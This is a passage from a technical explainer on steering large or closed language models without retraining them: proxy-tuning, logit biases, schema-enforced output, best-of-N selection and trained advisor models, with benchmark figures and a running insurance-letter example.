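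$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

Each $s$ is a model's list of logits for the text so far. All three models read the same text, the software combines their logits and chooses a token, and all three then read the text with that token added. In the train example, the calculation might look like this:

| | "late" | "early" | "full" |
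|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small tuned model's logits | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Small untuned model's logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference between the small models | −1 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Steered logits | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability before steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after steering | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

A logit bias of −1 on "late" and +1.5 on "early" would have the same effect at this one position, but the small models calculate a new difference at every step. If tuning taught the small model only that the railway's trains run early, both versions should score "late" about equally in "the late train to Leeds", so the difference there would be close to zero.

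Subtracting the small untuned model's logits removes what the small model predicted before tuning, so its lack of general knowledge doesn't make the large model's output worse. The same sum can also be read as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models, which is roughly what greater size contributes.

The method is an approximation even if the small models have learned the right change. If the large and small untuned models were identical, the formula would return the tuned model exactly. When they differ, the exact correction would also have to account for how the large model would finish the answer, as in the apology example. Mitchell and colleagues leave that part out because they can't compute it.

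The formula comes from DExperts (short for "decoding-time experts"), which Liu and two of the other proxy-tuning researchers published with colleagues in 2021. DExperts adds the logits of one model, called the expert, and subtracts those of another, called the anti-expert. According to Liu and colleagues, research of this kind mostly tried to control one attribute of a text, such as toxicity or sentiment. Proxy-tuning uses the same formula to imitate fine-tuning as a whole.

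### What proxy-tuning achieved on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues steered the base versions of Llama 2. For the first five rows of the table, the small models were the 7B (7-billion-weight) chat model and its base version. For the other rows, the tuned small model was trained on code, trivia or maths. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for toxicity.

| Test | 70B, untuned | 70B, steered | 70B, tuned directly | 7B, tuned, on its own |
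|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Maths word problems (GSM) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic output (ToxiGen) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Python functions (CodexEval), code model | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 68.9 |
| Python problems (DS-1000), code model | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 53.6 |
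| Trivia questions, trivia model | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 55.8 |
| Maths word problems, maths model | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 40.6 |

On the first five tests, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the directly tuned one. This figure exaggerates the benefit of steering, because an untuned base model barely answers questions. The tuned 7B model alone closes about 76% of the same gap. For a firm that has already tuned a small model, the useful comparison is with that model alone, which the steered 70B model beats by 5.5 points on open-ended instructions, 9 on maths and between 3 and 4 on TruthfulQA.

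TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The steered model's written answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while steering leaves its weights unchanged.

Caution may explain part of this result. Steering made words from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide" much more likely. Multiplying the difference between the small models by a larger factor kept making the answers more truthful, but they were most informative at a factor of only 0.4. The directly tuned model also scored 9 points higher than the steered model on the multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid an error by declining to answer.

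Steering was least useful for code. The steered 70B model did slightly better than the 7B code model on one test and worse on the other, and a steered 13B model did worse on both. A firm that has a small code model might as well use it alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that general training at a larger scale adds little once the small model has specialised.

Steering worked much better with small models trained on a single task. On maths, the steered 70B model beat the small specialist by 13 points. The steered model also used the layout of the specialist's training data, which marked each final answer with four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the steered solutions included this marker, although the large model had never seen the training examples. The insurer could use the same method to make a large model follow a fixed letter layout, if it had access to the model's logits.

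*ProxyThinker* (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to images, using small models that have learned to reason about pictures to steer larger untuned ones. The steered models perform competitively with large models that have had reinforcement fine-tuning.

### A test on GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens at each position. It also couldn't continue a partly written reply, so the researchers could steer only the first token.

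The researchers therefore used multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. The 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023, while GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. To make the small tuned model, they searched for ten articles about each question and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They then used the difference between the two small models' scores to adjust GPT-3.5's scores for the four letters.

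GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically significant, and notable given that the small models themselves scored only 28.4% before training and 37.2% after it. But the test was generous, because Liu and colleagues chose the small model's training articles by searching for the test questions, which is why they call it an "oracle". They also compared the steered GPT-3.5 only with the unsteered version. An insurer with the right articles would more naturally paste them into the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether steering would beat that.

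### Facts from the large model, manner from the small one

Mitchell and colleagues had already used the same formula in 2023, under the name emulated fine-tuning. They mainly wanted to separate what a model gains from its original training on large amounts of text from what it gains from later fine-tuning. The formula lets a researcher combine the gains from original training in a model of one size with the gains from fine-tuning in a model of another size.

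One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favors place names but can't identify the right one. The large untuned model has the right facts but doesn't reliably answer the question. Steering combines the two and produces the right city.

The researchers tested three families of open-weight models on 512 requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Combining a large untuned model with small-scale tuning gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one. The reverse combination mostly made answers more helpful. The 70% figure is rough, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 on 77%.

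The formula also lets a developer adjust behaviour without more training. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two differences in varying proportions. Changing the proportions smoothly shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. An insurer could likewise use two small models and adjust a single setting to make letters to brokers brisker than letters to bereaved customers.

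Running three models for every token is slow. In one test, the steered 70B model generated 6.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for a tuned 70B model on its own. But the small tuned model and the steered model usually choose the same token, so the small one can draft several tokens ahead and the other models can check them in one pass. This technique, called speculative decoding, raised the speed to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output.

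### Training the small model alongside the large one

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model on its own and combines it with the large one only at inference. *CPT* (Consistent Proxy Tuning, 2024) argues that this mismatch makes the result worse than it needs to be. Suppose the large model already gives "early" a high probability in a sentence where the small one had to learn to do so. The difference between the tuned and untuned small models still adds 1.5 to the logit for "early", so the steered model writes the word too often.

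Consistent Proxy Tuning includes the logits of the large model and the untuned small model in the calculation during training, so the small model learns only what the combination still lacks. In the conference version of *CPT*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) report significantly better results across a range of datasets and present the method as suitable for any classification task, which would include the insurer's letter sorting.

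Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, use only one small model, which they train to correct the large one. At each step, both models assign a probability to every token, and the software multiplies them and rescales:

$$p_i = \frac{b_i r_i}{\sum_j b_j r_j}$$

Here $b_i$ is the large model's probability for token $i$ and $r_i$ is the small model's. Multiplying $b_i$ by $r_i$ is the same as adding $\log r_i$ to the large model's logit. During training, the software compares the combined probabilities with the customer's text and adjusts only the small model. The researchers call the result Plugin.

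The Plugin method treats the large model's general training data as a noisy version of the text the customer wants. Fully correcting the noise would require a number for every pair of tokens, or about 10 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000. Plugin uses only one number per token, which can vary with the preceding text.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested Plugin on open-weight stand-ins for closed models. The table shows BLEU scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

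| Task | Plain prompt | Three examples in the prompt | Plugin | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 32.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Sentences from facts about people | 14.5 | 20.3 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Sentences using given concepts | 6.4 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

Plugin performed nearly as well as LoRA, which had access to the weights. Plugin's lead over prompting is harder to interpret, because training Plugin and choosing its settings used between 745 and 4,299 examples per task, while the prompt contained at most three. A prompt with hundreds of examples, or one from an optimiser such as GEPA, would have been a stronger baseline.

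Three people also compared Plugin's Adidas descriptions with those from the three-example prompt, and judged Plugin's closer to the real text in 81% of cases. But the steered model can match the style more closely and still get facts wrong. For example, it described a T-shirt as white when the product data listed it as grey. Hiranandani and colleagues warn that reweighting tokens may also be too limited for tasks such as complex reasoning.

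### One list of biases for every step

Cohen and colleagues tried the simplest version of the idea. They learned one logit bias for each token in the vocabulary and added the same biases at every step, so no small model had to run while the large one generated text.

To estimate the list, they have the model answer many training questions, score the answers and pick random positions in each. Every position adds to the tally of the token the model chose there:

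$$\hat{Z}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y_i = v\}\; e^{r_i/\tau}}{p_0(y_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $r_i$ is the reward for the answer it came from, and $p_0(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave that token there. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y_i = v\}$ is 1 if the token is $v$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability keeps common tokens from scoring high just because they are common. A token chosen with a probability of 0.01 counts 100 times, because the model would choose it at only about one in 100 similar positions.

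The bias for token $v$ is $\log(\hat{Z}(v) + \epsilon)$ minus the average of this logarithm over the vocabulary. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents extreme values for tokens that the model rarely or never wrote. When the reward is whether the answer was right, tokens from wrong answers add nothing to $\hat{Z}(v)$.

The ideal correction varies with the context, so a single list usually only approximates it. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting gain in average reward:

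$$\text{gain} \;\geq\; \frac{V}{R}\left(1-e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

The rewards range from 0 to $R$, $V$ measures how much they vary between the model's answers to the same question, and $T$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the fixed list and the ideal correction at any point, ignoring constants that softmax cancels.

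The condition for this guarantee is very hard to meet. Take a model that has a 30% chance of getting each question right, so that $V$ is 0.21, and let $R$ be 1 and $\tau$ be 0.5. The first term is then 0.18. For answers of 1,024 tokens, the second term is $11.3\varepsilon$, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.016. In the apology example, the correction for "late" alone was 1.43 at one step, and it would be quite different in another sentence. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a fixed list helps in practice.

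Cohen and colleagues tested their method only on open-weight models. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but they used only 45 test questions, so the gain is three more correct answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter did better than the fixed list.

The researchers also rewarded short answers while trying to preserve accuracy. Average length on MATH fell by 8% for Llama and 5% for Gemma 2 9B, and hardly changed for Qwen3 4B. These effects were modest, even though brevity seems well suited to a fixed list. Fine-tuning, by comparison, cut Llama's answers by about half.

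The list of biases learned for accuracy promoted tokens that end an answer or lay out a solution. It suppressed first names such as "Alice" and "Brian", as well as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which tend to appear when a model stops answering and starts imitating a textbook or web page. The list for brevity suppressed "Check", so it may shorten answers partly by removing useful checks. Neither list could indicate which theorem to use.

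### Where steering fails

Proxy-tuning can reduce performance when the large and small models have learned different things. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that the combination can perform worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone. The formula relies on the change the small model needed also being right for the large one. If the small model learned to guess at policy terms it had never seen, it may push the large model away from terms the large model had already learned.

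The paper addresses this by guiding the small model's training with a third model, so training requires no access to the large one. This raised accuracy by up to 5% over ordinary proxy-tuning on tests that included topic classification and question answering. The insurer should still use its own letters to compare the large model alone, the small tuned model alone and the two combined.

Vocabulary is a more basic obstacle, because the software can add two logits only if they refer to the same token. One model may have a single token for "underwriter" where another uses three. Liu and colleagues note that makers often publish the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even for closed models such as GPT-4. But the customer still needs a small model that uses the same tokenizer, or a method for translating between vocabularies. This problem did not arise in the GPT-3.5 experiment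 because both models had tokens for the letters A to D.

With truncated logprobs, the software can't calculate a new probability for a desired token that isn't on the list. In the maths experiment, steering could promote the four hash signs because the software had the large model's logit for every token. If it had only the top 20, any token to which the large model gave a very low probability would be missing. Even in the GPT-3.5 experiment, none of the four letters was among the top five tokens for 1.8% of the questions.

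In principle, logit bias offers a way round this. The customer could calculate the difference between the two small models' logits, send it to the API as a set of biases and ask for one token. The provider's software would add the biases to the large model's full logits, so the customer would never need to see those logits. The next request would contain the answer so far and new biases.

Sending a separate request for each token brings back the problem that limited the GPT-3.5 experiment. The API must be able to continue a partly written reply from an exact point, and providers have been removing this feature, known as prefilling. The method would also be slow, since a 500-token answer would take 500 requests, or more than four minutes at half a second each. With a 2,000-token prompt, the customer would send about 1.1 million input tokens instead of 2,000, though prompt caching could reduce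 the bill. Speculative decoding would help only if the API returned probabilities for text that the customer had drafted.

Cohen and colleagues' fixed list avoids these delays, because the customer sends it once and the provider applies it throughout the answer.

### What the strongest closed models still allow

The methods differ in what they need from the large model before and during use.

| Method | While preparing | While writing |
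|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning | Nothing | Full logits at every step |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning and Plugin | Full logits for the training texts | Full logits at every step |
| Learned logit bias | Sampled answers, with the probability of each chosen token | One logit bias for the whole answer |

None of these methods has a documented way to run in full on the strongest model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For instance, GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so a developer couldn't use Cohen and colleagues' method to learn a list of biases from it, but could still test a few hand-chosen biases on it.

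Steering is slightly more feasible with GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is turned off. The insurer could label its categories A to F, ask Luna for one label and use two small models to adjust the six labels' logprobs, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. This could work for sorting letters, which needs only one token per letter, but not for writing replies.

The methods are more practical on large open-weight models, where the user has all the logits and may want to avoid training them. For closed models, some researchers have stopped relying on probabilities, which *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes as "often inaccessible or unstable". *KnowProxy* trains its small model on knowledge and reasoning that the large model writes out as text.

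## What is left when the API returns only text?

A customer who gets only text back from GPT-6 Astra still has several ways to adapt its answers. The provider can force each answer into a format. The customer can draw several answers and keep the best one, or have a small model check or rewrite them. These methods are all decoding-time control because they act on what the closed model writes. The customer can also use prompting, by training a small model to write advice that goes into the closed model's prompt.

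### How a provider enforces a format

Suppose the insurer wants each letter sorted into one of three categories, with the result in JSON, such as `{"category":"complaint"}`. It sends the API a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take. As OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, the provider's software converts the schema into a grammar and enforces it by constrained decoding, setting the probability of every token that would break the grammar to 0. Ignoring spaces and line breaks, the answer grows like this:

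| Answer so far | What the grammar allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` |
| `{` | `"category"` |
| `{"category"` | `:` |
| `{"category":` | `"claim"`, `"complaint"` or `"renewal"` |
| `{"category":"complaint"` | `}` |

The model has a real choice only at the fourth step. Suppose it would have given "claim" a probability of 0.25 there, "complaint" 0.15 and "unclear" 0.60. The schema doesn't allow "unclear", so the software removes it and divides the other two by their total of 0.40. This raises "claim" to 0.625 and "complaint" to 0.375. The insurer receives a definite category for a letter that the model would most likely have labelled "unclear", and should probably add that option to its schema.

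The masking runs on the provider's servers, so the customer never needs the logits. In 2024, the first request with a new schema usually took up to 10 extra seconds while the software prepared the grammar, and later requests reused it.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, but this brought compliance only to 93% on the company's own test. Masking raised it to 100%. An answer can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through.

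Providers achieve high compliance partly by rejecting some schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that closed providers supported only a subset of the schema language but complied very reliably with the schemas they accepted. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a test that included current commercial models, the share of requests rejected because of the schema rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex. More than half of those rejections were due to limits on schema size or compilation. GPT-5.6 had little trouble, and 98.8% of its answers complied. A developer with a deeply nested schema should therefore test it on the exact model they plan to use, or split it up.

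Current models also produce readable JSON most of the time when the parser is lenient. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of recruitment AI, accepted JSON inside a code block or surrounded by other text. Its parser could read all 872 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.4% of those from Claude Opus 5, but only 34% of those from MiniMax-M3. MiniMax-M3 gave a clear verdict in every answer, so most of its lost marks came from formatting. At Claude Opus 5's rate, a program that sorts letters would still fail on 14 of 872 letters.

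Output that fits a schema can still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. With an enforced schema, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B produced valid output every time, but only 81.3% of its orders matched what the customer meant, compared with 83.0% without enforcement. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B also produced valid output every time with enforcement, but only 2% of its orders were correct. Without enforcement, its malformed answers would at least have alerted the developer to the problem.

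### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. One cause was that a model sometimes gave its answer before doing any reasoning. JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, and in a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply.

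The loss was smaller when Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

On classification, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode, perhaps because the format restricted it to the permitted answers. The insurer's letter sorting is more like that task than a maths problem.

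The study's conclusions were soon disputed in *Say What You Mean*, which Kurt wrote for .txt, a company that sells structured-output software and so has an interest in the answer. A blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), found the rebuttal compelling. For Llama 3 8B, it attributed most of the drop in performance to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the way the study extracted answers, but it still concluded that structured output can hurt. Some of the study's numbers do look like formatting failures. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and a parser failed on 60% of its JSON answers to those problems.

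In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of lower accuracy, the request for a format and masking. They asked models for a format with and without masking, and compared both with free text. On six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. If the request causes most of the loss, better masking software can't recover much of it.

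Without masking, only one of the four closed models, the older GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy on average. The other three, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored between 1 and 3 points higher in the required formats than in free text. But when OpenAI's software enforced a grammar for XML, another data format, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON.

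*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) suggests the opposite about the cause. On the MATH-500 problems, asking for the structure in the prompt lowered six models' scores by between 0.2 and 5.2 points, while enforcing it through masking could lower them far more. A model with 1 billion weights scored 24.6% in free text, 20.6% when the prompt asked for the structure and 6.0% when masking enforced it.

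A result from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, may help to reconcile the two. They prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the model has already finished its reasoning and the schema allows that answer. The probability of the correct answer becomes

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

where $P(y)$ is its probability without masking, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens at step $t$. No $Z$ is greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. In the letter example, $Z$ was 0.40 at the step that mattered, and "claim" rose from 0.25 to 0.625.

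The proof doesn't cover masking while the model is still working out the problem, when the effect depends on which lines of reasoning the mask removes. In tests on eleven open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masked output matched or beat unmasked output when the prompt and format were the same. The most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, such as text where the answer must be a whole number.

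These studies disagree about the cause, but they support the same remedy of letting the model reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second request. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model think before a single formatted answer improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) switches the mask on partway through a single answer. Its first version sometimes switched too early and cut the reasoning short, which lowered scores on GSM8K by more than 30%. Waiting for the model's end-of-text signal solved the problem.

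Closed models that reason before they answer should already get most of this benefit, if the schema applies only to the visible answer. For a model with reasoning off, the insurer can put a reasons field before the category field.

### Drawing several answers

Best-of-N samples $N$ answers to the same prompt, without changing how the model writes, and uses a checker to choose one. If each answer has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent answers passes is $1 - 0.7^N$, or about 0.94 for eight answers. Tests come close to being such a checker for programs, but letters to customers have no checker that reliable.

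Selection also changes the distribution of answers, and there is a formula for how much. Rank every possible answer by the share of answers that score below it, a number $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

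For $N = 8$ this is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2. It grows slowly, reaching 3.9 for 128 draws. The formula is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound when they do. With the insurer's pass-or-fail checker, where all the acceptable answers tie, eight draws move the distribution by 0.93. Steering methods aim for a reward-weighted target distribution that has a penalty in the same units, so the two approaches can be compared on how far they depart from the original model.

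A small KL divergence doesn't mean that the answers have improved. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is a courteous letter that promises a payout the policy excludes, and the checker gives these letters its highest score, the acceptable 30% a lower one, and everything else the lowest. If the insurer picks the highest-scoring of $N$ letters, it gets an acceptable one with probability $0.99^N - 0.69^N$.

| Answers drawn | Perfect checker | Flawed checker |
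|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 32 | over 99% | 72% |
| 128 | over 99% | 28% |

The first few draws mostly help the insurer find a good letter, but later draws mostly raise the chance of picking a rare bad letter that the checker scores too highly. By 128 draws, the insurer would do better to send the first letter it gets.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this trade-off is general. Leaving out constant factors, the average quality of the chosen answer falls short of that of a better way of answering by at most

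$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error on the model's answers. $C$ measures how rarely the model produces what the better method would. If that method always gives one of the acceptable 30%, $C$ is about 3.3. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows without limit. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best $N$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which differ from prompt to prompt and are seldom known to the user.

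Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also needs only sampled answers and scores. It sets a threshold $\lambda$ from the scores and then picks answers at random, with weights of

$$w = \max\left(0, \frac{r - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ controls the caution. The software chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Take four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and set $\beta$ to 0.2. The threshold comes out at 0.4, so the first two answers get no weight, and the last is three times as likely as the third. Because no weight can exceed 3 in this example, a misleading letter with a 1% chance of appearing can't rise much above 3%, however many answers the insurer draws.

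Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small open-weight model, with 8,192 draws per question. On GSM8K with the weakest scorer, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were within the margin of error. For a customer drawing eight answers from a paid API, a better scorer would probably help more than a better selection rule. The insurer can estimate the right $N$ by trying several values on a sample of letters and having staff grade the winners.

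### Small models that rank or rewrite answers

In 2024, two projects placed a small trained model between a closed model and its user. In BBox-Adapter, the closed model proposed several ways to continue a partial answer, the small model scored them, and the search continued from the best. This is best-of-N applied step by step, and it can drop a bad line of argument before the rest of the answer depends on it. Aligner used a small model, trained on pairs of original and corrected answers, to rewrite the closed model's finished answer.

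Ranking partial answers and rewriting the closed model's output are both harder to justify with today's models. Ranking works best when the API can continue from an exact point, as it could with prefilled replies. A developer can paste the unfinished answer into a new prompt instead, but the closed model may rephrase it or start again. Reasoning models also do much of their reasoning in hidden text that an outside program can't rank. Rewriting needs no special access, but the weaker model produces the final text and may replace a correct sentence about a policy with a smoother but wrong one.

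Guide models avoid both problems because the closed model still writes the whole answer. One version of the method in *How to Train Your Advisor* is close to Aligner with the roles reversed. The closed model drafts an answer, the small model comments on it, and the closed model revises.

### Training a model to give advice

An optimiser such as GEPA produces one prompt for every case, whereas a guide model writes new advice for each. Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, write the combined system as

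$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z g(z \mid x)\, c(a \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the request, $z$ the advice, $a$ the answer, $g$ the guide and $c$ the closed model. Training changes only $g$. The guide writes several pieces of advice for the same request, the closed model answers once with each, and a scoring function grades the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the advice behind the high-scoring answers more likely.

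*How to Train Your Advisor* used this method with small open-weight Qwen models as guides. One task was to calculate a person's tax from their details and the official instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone and 52.0% with advice from an untrained guide, which evidently led it away from correct answers. GEPA's prompt raised the score with advice to 58.4%, and training the guide raised it to 76.8%. Another task was translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and 45.8 with the trained guide. GEPA made no difference on this task.

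The guides also learned preferences that nobody had written down. Several people each wanted reviews of a particular length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and the guide's only feedback in training was how close each review came to that length. For Matei, who wanted 10 words, the guide recommended 500 to 600 before training and 8 to 10 afterward. With 100 people, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.62 out of 1 on its own, 0.63 with everyone's preferences in its prompt, and 0.85 with the guide. A firm that already knows its customers' preferences could simply have ordinary software insert the relevant one into the prompt. The guide is more useful when the firm has only ratings of past letters.

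Advice from a trained guide can't add much when the closed model already knows what the guide could learn. A guide trained on MATH-500 gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement. When the answering model's weights are available, training it directly works better than training a guide. On Kalamang, the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained guide and 42.4 when trained directly with reinforcement learning, so the guide achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

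ExecTune starts from the observation that good advice is useless if the closed model can't follow it. Its training has two stages:

1. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, writes a strategy for each training problem. The closed model tries to solve the problem with it. If the attempt fails, the strong model revises the strategy. The guide then learns by supervised fine-tuning from the strategies that worked.
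2. Reinforcement learning improves the guide further, using a reward with several parts.

With the paper's symbols simplified, that reward is

$$I\,(R + b + gJ - kD)$$

$R$ is the score for the final answer, $b$ is a small bonus, and $J$ is another model's rating of the strategy. $D$ is how much worse the closed model's answer is with the advice than without it, or 0 if it is no worse. The constants $g$ and $k$ set the weights. If the guide fails to put its strategy in the required layout, $I$ is 0 and so is the whole reward, even when the answer is right. $J$ is also 0 if the guide gives away the solution, because the guide is meant to supply a strategy for the closed model to carry out.

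Lingam and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to guide Claude 3.5 Haiku in maths and Claude 3 Haiku in programming. They trained the programming guide on KodCode problems, so HumanEval tests whether its advice works on problems from another source. All figures are percentages.

| System | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide answering alone, untrained | 73.4 | 47.5 | 71.4 |
| Closed model alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
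| Closed model with three similar examples | 76.0 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| With untrained guide | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| With guide after first stage | 81.1 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
| With guide trained by the Advisor method | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| With ExecTune guide | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

The maths result is hard to interpret because the tiny guide was already better at GSM8K than the closed model it advised, and the comparison doesn't include a guide trained to answer the questions itself. Much of the gain might therefore come from the guide solving the problems and passing its work to the closed model. The KodCode result is more convincing, because the guide alone was far weaker than Claude 3 Haiku and the pair did much better than either alone. Lingam and colleagues also don't compare ExecTune with fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model that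 Amazon's customers could tune.

Lingam and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku with the guide came within 1.7 points of Claude Sonnet 4 at 38% lower cost. That comparison covers the cost of answering requests but not of training. Training with the Advisor method on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice per example in each pass, takes 32,000 requests. *How to Train Your Advisor* estimates that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so its experiments used cheap closed models for training. Most of the experiments also ran on a machine with eight H100 processors. The version that comments on a draft needs two calls to the closed model for every answer.

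### Using the same advice with another model

Training a guide with a cheap model is useful only if the guide's advice also helps the expensive one. *How to Train Your Advisor* tested this by using trained guides with new closed models, without further training. For the software task, lower numbers in the table are better because the guide had learned to reduce the steps an agent takes to fix a fault.

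| Task | Guide trained with | Used with | Without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Review length, reward out of 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Software, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
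| Software, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

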